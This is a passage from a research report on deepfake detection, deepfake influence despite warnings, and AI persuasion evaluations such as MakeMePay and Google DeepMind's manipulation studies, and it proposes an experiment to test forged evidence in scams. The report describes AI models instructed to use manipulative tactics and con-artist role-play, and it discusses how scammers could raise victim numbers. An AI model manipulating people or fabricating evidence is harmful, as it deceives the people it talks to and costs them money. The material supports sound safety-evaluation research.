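Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, asked 1,276 people to classify images, sound clips and videos as real or fake. Overall accuracy was 51.2%, ranging from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for video with sound. Participants were right about 64.6% of the genuine items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. They called the other 61.2% of the synthetic items real, almost the same share as for the genuine items, so most of their success with genuine items came from a tendency to answer "real".

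In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found that people were better at telling older synthetic speech from real speech. When listeners heard one clip at a time, they caught 73% of the fakes but also mistook 32% of the genuine recordings for fakes. The researchers suspect that knowing about the fakes made people more sceptical.

| Study and material | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | *d′* |
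|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues, mixed media | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.09 |
| Mai and colleagues, speech | 73.0% | 32.2% | 1.07 |
| Pasternak and colleagues, video, hearing viewers | 87.1% | 11.2% | 2.35 |
| Pasternak and colleagues, video, deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers | 82.5% | 29.7% | 1.47 |

(The first two values of *d′* are calculated from the published averages.)

The two groups in the study by Pasternak and colleagues identified fake clips at almost the same rate and differed mainly in how often they rejected genuine ones. Responses to genuine clips matter even more for interpreting the results of profoundly deaf participants who watched clips in which only the sound was fake. They called 41.2% of these clips fake, but they also called 33.3% of genuine clips fake. That difference could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that they could detect fake sound, which they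 could barely hear.

False alarms may also explain why people ignore their own suspicions. Suppose 10 of the next 1,000 calls a man receives use a cloned voice, and he judges them as well as the listeners in Mai and colleagues' experiment did. He will correctly suspect about 7 clones and wrongly suspect about 319 genuine callers. If he hung up every time, about 98% of the people he cut off would be genuine. (He would probably suspect fewer callers if he knew how rare clones were, but then he would miss more of them.)

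### How well people recognise current fakes

Estimates of detection accuracy vary so much that an average is of little use. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a review of 56 papers in which people detected audio deepfakes an average of 62% of the time, but notes that this figure came from only eight estimates and had a wide confidence interval.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early set of experiments in which 2,215 recruited participants tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. In the first experiment, on speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, accuracy was 57% for transcripts, 81% for audio and 86% for video with sound. Sound and pictures gave people more flaws to notice. When the researchers later improved the deepfakes, participants caught 83% of those voiced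 by an actor but 72% of those with AI-generated speech.

In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), viewers were 60% accurate on 36 clips, half of them made with newer video generators, including Google's Veo 3. They often mistook real nature clips for AI. Part of the drop from 86% must be due to the material, since people know how Biden and Trump talk but don't know a stretch of coastline that well.

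Yet the hearing participants in Pasternak and colleagues' 2026 study judged 88% of clips correctly. They sat with a researcher, could replay each clip and knew they were looking for fakes. Participants overall caught 88.6% of the face-swapped clips, which the researchers made with the model underlying a package marketed for deepfake scams. So the software some scammers use leaves visible flaws, at least in a recording that viewers can study.

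People on a real call have more to think about than whether the voice is real. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) cites research in which inattentive listeners did close to chance at detecting synthetic speech. Groh and colleagues describe a similar result for video. People who first answered questions about how likeable a clip was, and only then judged whether the person in it was real, were right 51% of the time.

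How well people recognize AI voices in scam calls is harder to judge. *Can You Tell It's AI?* used recordings of two men reading four scam scripts, calmly and urgently, and matching versions in two stock AI voices. The 22 listeners classified 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly, which the researchers call worse than chance. But listeners could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as wrong. Random picks from the three answers would score 33%, so the result doesn't show that people did worse than guessing. With only four voices and 22 listeners, it is also weak evidence about scam calls in general. The researchers did not ask whether anyone would have done what the caller wanted.

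Training has helped little so far. In Mai and colleagues' study, hearing five examples of fake speech beforehand improved listeners' scores only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not improve their answers. Mai and colleagues also describe an experiment with faces in which examples and tips helped people catch more fakes but also made them reject more genuine photos. Counting only the fakes caught would therefore overstate the benefit of such training.

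### Matching a clone to its owner

A scammer posing as someone's grandson needs a voice that sounds like the grandson, not just one that sounds human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recorded 220 people and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs. They then played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning that some of the voices were artificial, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both.

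| Pair of clips | Median listener's share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11.1% |

The last row matters for judging what AI adds. A human impostor who happens to sound like the grandson would fail this test most of the time, and a clone would usually pass it. (A skilled mimic might do better than the impostor, since the researchers only picked the most similar voice among their speakers.)

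In a second experiment, 300 other listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real, giving a *d′* of about 0.73. A clone can therefore sound like the right person but still somewhat artificial.

But the listeners had never met the speakers, so the result doesn't show how often a clone would fool a relative. Lavan and colleagues point to research suggesting that people remember the voices of partners and friends well, but make more mistakes with voices they know only slightly. If that carries over to clones, a clone of a senior manager she barely knows should fool an employee more easily than a clone of her husband. *VIPBench* (2026), a newer collection of listeners' judgements about cloned voices, can't be used to test this, because all 100 of its speakers are public figures.

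### Does suspicion stop people?

The few studies that measured both suspicion and its consequences found weak connections. How realistic people found ViKing's voice had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what they did, and so did people's skill at spotting phishing emails. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak connection with belief. Among people who saw a deepfake accusation without a warning, those who thought it fake were less inclined to believe it, but the correlation was only −0.24 for one version of the video and −0.10 for another. None of these correlations would account for more than about 6% of the variation in what people did or believed.

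A questionnaire rating is a crude measure of suspicion, so the true connections may be stronger. But other evidence also suggests that many people comply despite their doubts. At least a third of ViKing's targets apparently recognised an AI and complied anyway, and *Can You Tell It's AI?* cites a 2019 study by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls despite expressing suspicion.

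People don't always take an artificial voice as a sign of a scam. One listener in *Can You Tell It's AI?* was certain a voice was artificial but assumed the bank had generated it for customer service.

### Deepfake confessions with a warning attached

Researchers can test the second link more directly by telling people that a video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) did this in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe in the first two experiments, and a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat in the third. Some first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, or received no warning.

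The researchers then asked whether the person was guilty and why. The table shows how many people said yes and cited the video's content. The genuine videos showed an actor reading the same script.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake (first experiment) | | | 40 of 75 (53%) |
| Bribe, deepfake (second experiment) | 32 of 37 (86%) | 25 of 40 (63%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
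| Bribe, genuine (second experiment) | 35 of 39 (90%) | 32 of 39 (82%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |
| Meat, deepfake (third experiment) | 49 of 56 (88%) | | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Meat, genuine (third experiment) | 50 of 60 (83%) | | 45 of 57 (79%) |

Across the three experiments, 81 of the 93 people who received no warning (87%) relied on the deepfake. Telling people specifically that the video was fake reduced reliance considerably, but 84 of the 159 people who received this warning (53%) still relied on it.

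Some people who were warned may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said they thought the deepfake was fake. In this group, 28 of 52, 21 of 47 and 15 of 30 people relied on it in the three experiments, or 64 of 129 in total (50%). Subtracting them from everyone who was warned before seeing a deepfake leaves 70 people who did not conclude that it was fake, of whom 45 (64%) relied on it. People who recognised the fake were therefore about 15 percentage points less likely to rely on it, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 29. Recognition was not randomly assigned, so this gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

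The general warning didn't make people more likely to say that the video was fake, but it reduced their belief in the official's guilt, whether the video was fake or genuine. It seems to have made people more cautious about video in general without helping them tell real from fake.

### An accusation from a discredited witness

Spearing and colleagues tried to weaken a deepfake's influence further by discrediting the person in it. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a video in which an AI-generated witness named a local politician as the driver. Before watching, half of these viewers read that somebody had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was probably false. A control group saw no video.

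In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning and the bad reputation each reduced belief that the politician was guilty. Together they removed only about half of the effect the video had with a respectable witness and no warning. People who saw any of the four versions believed in the politician's guilt more than the control group did.

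The warning made less difference when the witness was already disreputable. Spearing and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but the result makes sense if the warning and the witness's bad reputation raised doubts in the same people, because those who already disbelieved a convicted fraudster would have little belief left to lose.

### Why a fake can persuade people who disbelieve it

Spearing and colleagues explain the lasting influence with a theory about how people understand events. People use the accusation to explain who was driving. If they discard it, they no longer know who the driver was, and they find that gap uncomfortable enough to keep relying on the discredited accusation. In a scam, a bank clerk who tells a grandmother that the video of her grandson is fake leaves the same kind of gap, because she still doesn't know where he is. According to this theory, putting her grandson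 on the phone should work much better than a warning, because it replaces the false account with a true one.

People can also reasonably take a claim seriously after rejecting the evidence for it, as with a ransom demand that comes with an obviously forged photo. The official in the bribery video could have been corrupt even if the recording was fake, though participants had no other reason to think so.

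The experiments may exaggerate the effect. Both the man participants had to judge and the fake of him were fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have lost track of what counted as real within the story. With no other information, a participant might have treated the confession as part of the plot.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's first two experiments, the control group watched a video in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Spearing and colleagues' control group never heard the politician accused. In both cases, the deepfake supplied both the claim and the evidence for it, so a written accusation with the same warning might have had just as much lasting influence.

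### What a warning has to say

Labels on AI-made content reduce belief more than they change what people intend to do. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11.

A label that only identifies the source as AI may not reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy messages and found what its title states. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, labels changed how participants saw a flattering chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade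 them did reduce persuasion. About 98% of its control group already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label saying so would have given them almost no new information.

These studies used policy arguments and conversations rather than demands for money, but they suggest that a bank should warn a customer that the caller wants to steal from her, rather than that the voice may be artificial. The investment experiment is consistent with this, because labels giving the probability that a post was a scam reduced the amount people invested in the labelled posts.

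*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a real scam. Participants watch a simulated scam call, some receive AI-generated alerts during it, and the researchers measure whether participants would end the call. Before it starts, however, everyone reads that the call may be either a scam or a genuine notice from a prosecutor's office. This already warns them, so the design probably understates the effect of an unexpected alert.

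### When a bad fake costs the scammer

Fabricated evidence could also backfire. Suppose 20% of people would pay after hearing the story alone. In the first row of the invented table at the start of this section, a fake that 60% of people spot lowers compliance to 19%, so the scammer would do better using the story alone. The fake starts to lower compliance when more than 57% of people spot it. In the second row, most people inclined to pay do so even after spotting the fake, so sending it raises compliance no matter how many people spot it.

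Fake evidence may sometimes backfire by making people doubt the story it is meant to support. When Spearing and colleagues warned participants about the deepfake, the participants also rated the voiceover introducing the witness as less reliable, so distrust of a video can spread to whatever comes with it. A target who notices a badly forged photo might stop believing a story she had half accepted. In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, the same witness was less convincing with a British accent than with an Indian one. The researchers suggest that British participants noticed more flaws in the artificial voice when it had their own accent. If so, noticeable flaws make a fake less effective, but both versions still increased belief in the politician's guilt.

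None of these experiments tested whether people comply less when a story comes with a poor fake than when they hear the story alone. The control groups didn't hear the story, so a video could have weakened the accusation even if people who saw it complied more than those who heard no accusation.

Some research on beliefs compares a false text with and without a fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review, describes one experiment in which adding doctored photos to a false text made it more credible. Groh and colleagues cite another in which a deepfake of a Dutch politician was about as persuasive as the text alone, although viewers found it much less credible than the real video it came from. Neither experiment shows a fake backfiring by making the text less persuasive, but researchers usually try to make their fakes good. An experiment on backfiring would need deliberately bad fakes,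 a group that gets only the story, and a request that people can refuse.

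## How evaluations of AI persuasion handle fabricated evidence

Some AI developers test how far their models can change what people, or simulated people, believe or do. These persuasion evaluations could measure what fabricated evidence adds, because the testers decide what the model may say and show. Most have so far tested only words, and the largest benchmark with pictures and video measures how these affect other AI models.

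### Political opinions and a simulated con artist

In 2024, OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o, a model that could write and speak. The voice tests included more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2024). The AI's audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans. Conversations with the AI were 65% as effective as conversations with a person, according to News Arena India. DT Next reports that the measured effects had almost disappeared a week later, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips, though this would not matter in a scam where the victim pays within an hour.

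OpenAI rated the model's text a medium risk for persuasion and its voice a low risk. It compared AI writing with professional writing and AI audio with human audio, so the ratings don't show that people find text more persuasive than speech.

In these tests, the voice served only to deliver the words. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on the model, explains that the company allowed GPT-4o to speak only in preset voices and blocked any output that strayed from them, so the released model couldn't imitate a relative's voice, such as a grandson's. This safeguard is sensible, but scammers can clone voices with other software, and OpenAI's tests didn't estimate how much a cloned voice would add to the effect of the words.

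Both persuasion tests in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, used AI models in place of people. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark", who has supposedly just received $100. The con artist tries to talk the mark into handing some of it over. GPT-4.5 got a payment from GPT-4o in 57% of 1,000 conversations, often by asking for only $2 or $3. OpenAI's deep research system got the most money, 21% of the total available. If all of GPT-4.5's successes had brought in $3, it would have collected less than 2%. (In the other test, MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 got GPT-4o to say a secret codeword 72% of the time.)

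The 57% figure has no baseline, and GPT-4o might often give $3 of imaginary money to a model that simply asked for it without a false story. OpenAI acknowledged that it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion also depends on how messages are personalized, distributed and repeated, but it did not list forged evidence among these factors.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has added MakeMePay to its collection of evaluations. UK AISI's *Make Me Pay* describes it as a test of "susceptibility to social engineering attacks", although the model being evaluated plays the con artist. The score also depends on the model playing the target, so it can rise because the con artist improved or because the testers chose a more gullible target.

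AISI researchers have also worked on experiments with people, including one by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites. It found that AI political arguments persuaded people mainly through the amount of factual information in them, while personalization and model size mattered less. A statistic quoted in a chat is a kind of claimed evidence, because the reader is told that support exists but doesn't see it. Text-only tests can therefore capture part of the effect of evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024) likewise tested written arguments on human readers.

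### Two companies' risk frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks, and it no longer includes persuasion. To be tracked, a capability must now create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.

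Scams would probably fail the severity test no matter how well AI forged evidence. The highest estimate of American losses to online scams in 2025, mentioned earlier, was $148 billion. A model that raised those losses by a fifth would add about $30 billion, which is still far below the test's threshold.

OpenAI now handles persuasion by prohibiting political campaigning with its products, investigating misuse, and supporting provenance standards, which attach a record of origin to media. These standards are more relevant to forged evidence than the earlier tests were, but they help a scammer's target only if the scammer's software attaches the record and the target looks at it.

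Commenting on the change in Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that persuasion isn't even among the capabilities OpenAI has marked for further research. The description of one of those capabilities, long-range autonomy, mentions social engineering, but only as a step in a larger operation such as a cyberattack.

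By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. The version of April 17, 2026 still included the threshold, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the threshold exploratory and says it covers direct interactions between people and AI. It might therefore not cover a model that makes a fake video for a human scammer to send.

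### Ten thousand people and one chatbot

To develop tests for this threshold, Google DeepMind ran the nine studies in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side of a choice about investments, public policy or food supplements. The rest discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told to push one side. In half of these conversations, they also told it to use manipulative tactics.

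The table compares the cards with the model given those extra instructions, using rates calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" includes only people who began on the other side.

| Topic | Changed sides, cards | Changed sides, model | Committed money, cards | Committed money, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
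| Supplements | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed people's beliefs much more than it changed what they did with their money. The only financial effect clearly larger than chance would explain was the 10-point rise for investments. Even that is hard to interpret, because the measure appears to count everyone who invested their small bonus, including those who had rejected the model's advice. Reporting only beliefs would make the model look far more dangerous to people's savings.

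The model could send only text. The researchers counted how often it used eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt, but inventing evidence was not one of them. If the model had made up a study or claimed to have a recording, the researchers would have counted the message only if it also used a listed tactic. The paper explicitly excludes the use of AI to produce deceptive material, which is how a scammer would use an image generator.

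King writes that the next studies will cover audio, video and image "inputs", as well as models that can take actions. It isn't clear whether participants will see forged material or whether the researchers mean to test how a model exploits what people show it.

### Benchmarks with pictures

*MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark, or standard set of test problems, that comes closest to comparing no evidence, claimed evidence and shown evidence. It pairs 450 written conversations, in which one party tries to persuade another, with 62,160 images and 4,756 videos made with AI. Each conversation has a version with words only, a version that adds a written description of the image or video, and a version that includes the image or video itself.

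However, AI models play the people being persuaded, and humans only checked the quality of the material and the scoring. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when persuasion is earlier and stronger. A model that agrees completely after the first message scores 1, one that agrees completely after the third scores 0.5, and one that never agrees scores 0. The figures reported here are the averages of the published scores for the six models.

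| Type of conversation | Words only | Words and description | Words and picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Misinformation | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In the sales conversations, the description alone produced slightly more than half of the gain. In the misinformation conversations it produced less than a third, so most of the gain came from the picture or video itself. This split is approximate because the researchers measured agreement differently in the two rows and adjusted the wording to suit the pictures. If people reacted like these models, showing them a forgery would be considerably more persuasive than only claiming that one exists.

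The benchmark also tests whether evidence matters more to doubters. In the sales conversations, Qiu and colleagues told the models how strongly they preferred their original choice. Pictures and video raised the average score by 0.155 when the preference was weak and 0.154 when it was very strong. The researchers say the pictures cushioned the effect of stubbornness, which is true in relative terms. As the preference grew stronger, the score fell by 39% with words alone and by 25% with pictures. In absolute terms both scores fell by 0.10, so the pictures added about the same amount for doubters as for others.

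It is doubtful how far this result applies to people, because it depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. Pictures raised GPT-4o's score by 0.15 when it played a character in the conversation, but lowered it by 0.01 when it acted as an assistant that had to stick to its user's stated preference.

In *PVP* (2025), human judges scored how persuasive images were for 596 messages on 20 everyday topics, and the dataset also records the judges' psychological characteristics. Like the ratings in the voice-phishing survey, these scores are opinions about persuasiveness and don't measure whether people do what a message asks. *Visual Persuasion* studies how edited images affect what AI agents click or buy, which will matter if people let such agents spend their money.

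Models don't seem to be good substitutes for human judges of pictures. *Do Vision–Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* found that models were poor at telling persuasive images from unpersuasive ones and rated too many images as highly persuasive. Tests that use models as simulated victims may therefore overstate how much a forged photo adds to a scam's persuasiveness.

| Test | Who is persuaded | Outcome | What they see or hear |
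|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writing, 2024 | People | Political opinion | Text |
| GPT-4o voice, 2024 | People | Political opinion | Speech |
| Anthropic's arguments, 2024 | People | Opinion | Text |
| MakeMePay, 2025 | An AI model | Giving imaginary money | Text |
| Gemini 3 Pro studies, 2026 | People | Belief, petitions, small sums | Text |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | AI models | Agreement or belief | Text, images and video |
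| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | People | Saying they would or might comply | Recorded speech or a transcript |

### How a test can err in either direction

Suppose a developer tests a chat model on the arrest story from the start of this report, using text alone. With the invented rates, 20% of people pay after hearing the story, or 24% if it includes a claim that a video exists. A scammer who combines the same model with a video generator gets 31% to pay. The text-only test therefore understates the risk by 7 to 11 percentage points. It could also rank two models wrongly if the one that writes better can't produce images and the other can.

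Letting the model create its own images would only partly solve this. GPT-4o was limited to preset voices, but people could still play a cloned voice made with other software. Testers should therefore supply forgeries from other software when the model can't make them.

A developer who showed everyone the AI video and reported only the 31% would make the opposite mistake and overstate AI's effect, because 20% would have paid without a video and 30% after seeing a conventional forgery. OpenAI's "net new" criterion raises the same issue, and under its framework OpenAI judges help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Researchers testing forged evidence could use the same baseline by giving a human editor with 2021 software the same time and budget as someone using AI. They should also record whether the editor fails to finish the video in an hour, because scammers can't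 use a forgery they don't have time to make.

### Running the four calls

No ethics board should let researchers tell a grandmother that her grandson is in jail. Researchers could instead use a milder story with the same structure, in which an inspector has caught him on a train without a ticket and he needs £5 within the hour.

The researchers would recruit pairs of relatives. The grandson would provide photos and video clips and agree to their use. The grandmother would receive £20 in a study account, which is hers to keep or spend. Some weeks later she would get a message from an unfamiliar number, in one of four versions:

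1. The story only.
2. The story, plus the claim that a video shows him with the inspector.
3. The story, plus a video of that scene made with ordinary editing software.
4. The story, plus a video of that scene made with a generative model.

All four messages should describe the same scene, so that the video adds evidence but no new information. A computer should choose the version when the recipient opens the message, because people who never open it would dilute any difference between the groups. If she rings her grandson to check, he should answer truthfully, and the researchers should count her as having refused. They should also keep suspicious people in the results, although the experiments on false confessions left them out.

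If 16% of people would pay after the story alone, the researchers would need about 260 people per group (1,040 in all) for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 26% with a two-sided 5% test. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 20%, they would need about 1,440 per group (5,760 in all). The 16% figure is close to the overall rate in both the fake-agency experiment and the voice-phishing survey, although those two counted compliance more loosely. Correcting for three planned comparisons would increase these sample sizes by roughly a third.

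The comparison between AI and conventional forgery would still have the least statistical power. With 1,440 people per group, it could reliably detect a gap of about 5 percentage points or more. Detecting a rise from 26% to 28% would take about 7,700 people per group. A developer could reasonably test first whether any good forgery increases compliance much, and leave this comparison for later.

A fifth group could receive a deliberately bad forgery, to test whether it leads to less compliance than no video. A sixth could talk to the model under test, which would choose its own words and when to offer evidence. The sixth group would show the total risk from the model, while the first four would show how much of that risk comes from the evidence.

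### Consent, debriefing and simulated victims

Participants would have to agree beforehand that they might receive a staged message, without being told its subject. This would make some of them warier, though less so if the message arrived several months later. Researchers ran the fake-agency experiment without specific consent, but an ethics board would be less likely to allow that in a study that copies a relative's face. Researchers would also have to exclude people who might be badly frightened, and those people may be the easiest to deceive.

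In the Gemini studies, participants watched a video and read an explanation afterwards, then had to pass a quiz about it. Here the grandson should phone his grandmother as soon as she has decided, because telling her that the video was fake might not undo its influence. The researchers should return any money she sent, delete the forgeries and contact her again later. She might stop trusting real calls from her grandson.

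Asking for only £5 keeps the experiment harmless but limits what it can show. Someone might send £5 on a weak story but want much better proof before sending £5,000. Researchers could randomly vary the sum between £5 and £20 to see whether the video's effect grows with the amount requested, but they would still have to extrapolate to scams that take people's life savings.

Simulated victims cost far less than real participants and can't be hurt, so they are useful for finding faults in the materials before recruiting people. But they have no real relatives to call to check a story and no money to lose. They may also change how the persuading model behaves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies to real people when told to manipulate them, and in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants. Without that instruction,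 the figures were 8.8% and 22.3%. The researchers attributed this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse, though they could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the results.

Developers who want to use simulated victims regularly should first run the same four versions on both people and models. A simulation could get the overall compliance rate right and still be badly wrong about how much fake evidence adds to the effect of words alone.

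### More persuasive scams or more of them

Even a well-measured added effect is only part of the risk, because the number of victims also depends on how many people a scammer can reach:

victims = contacts × compliance rate

| Change | Contacts | Compliance | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Scams 22% more persuasive | 1,000 | 12.2% | 122 |
| Twice as many contacts | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
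| Both | 2,000 | 12.2% | 244 |

The 22% is taken from the Canadian investment experiment, where it described play money rather than victims. A forgery would have to double the compliance rate to match the effect of doubling the contacts. A scammer who doubles the contacts by taking less care still gets more victims as long as more than 5% comply.

The costs of automated voice calls suggest that AI is already making it cheaper to contact people, and romance-baiting could grow in the same way. In a scam company that Gressel and colleagues studied in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust by text, and AI could do much of that work. The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them.

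Persuasiveness matters more when targets are few and valuable. Suppose 20 companies could each lose $5 million to a scammer posing as an executive, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Raising the success rate by 22%, from 10% to 12.2%, adds 0.44 successes on average, worth $2.2 million. Doubling the 1,000 ordinary contacts adds 100 victims, but at $600 each they bring in only $60,000. The scammer can't easily double the number of suitable companies, and a second attempt on the same finance office may alert the staff.

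Fabricated evidence also matters when scammers have already put a lot of work into each target. Gressel and colleagues found that low-level workers win targets' trust and then pass the valuable ones to senior operators. If a target then asks for a video call and the operator can't provide one, weeks of conversation may be wasted. A convincing fake could be worth making in such cases even if it had no effect on most people.

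An experiment that asks ordinary volunteers for £5 would miss most of this. Companies could test it on their own finance staff, many of whom already receive simulated phishing emails. They could stage a request from an executive, with and without a forged video, and block any payment before it left the bank.
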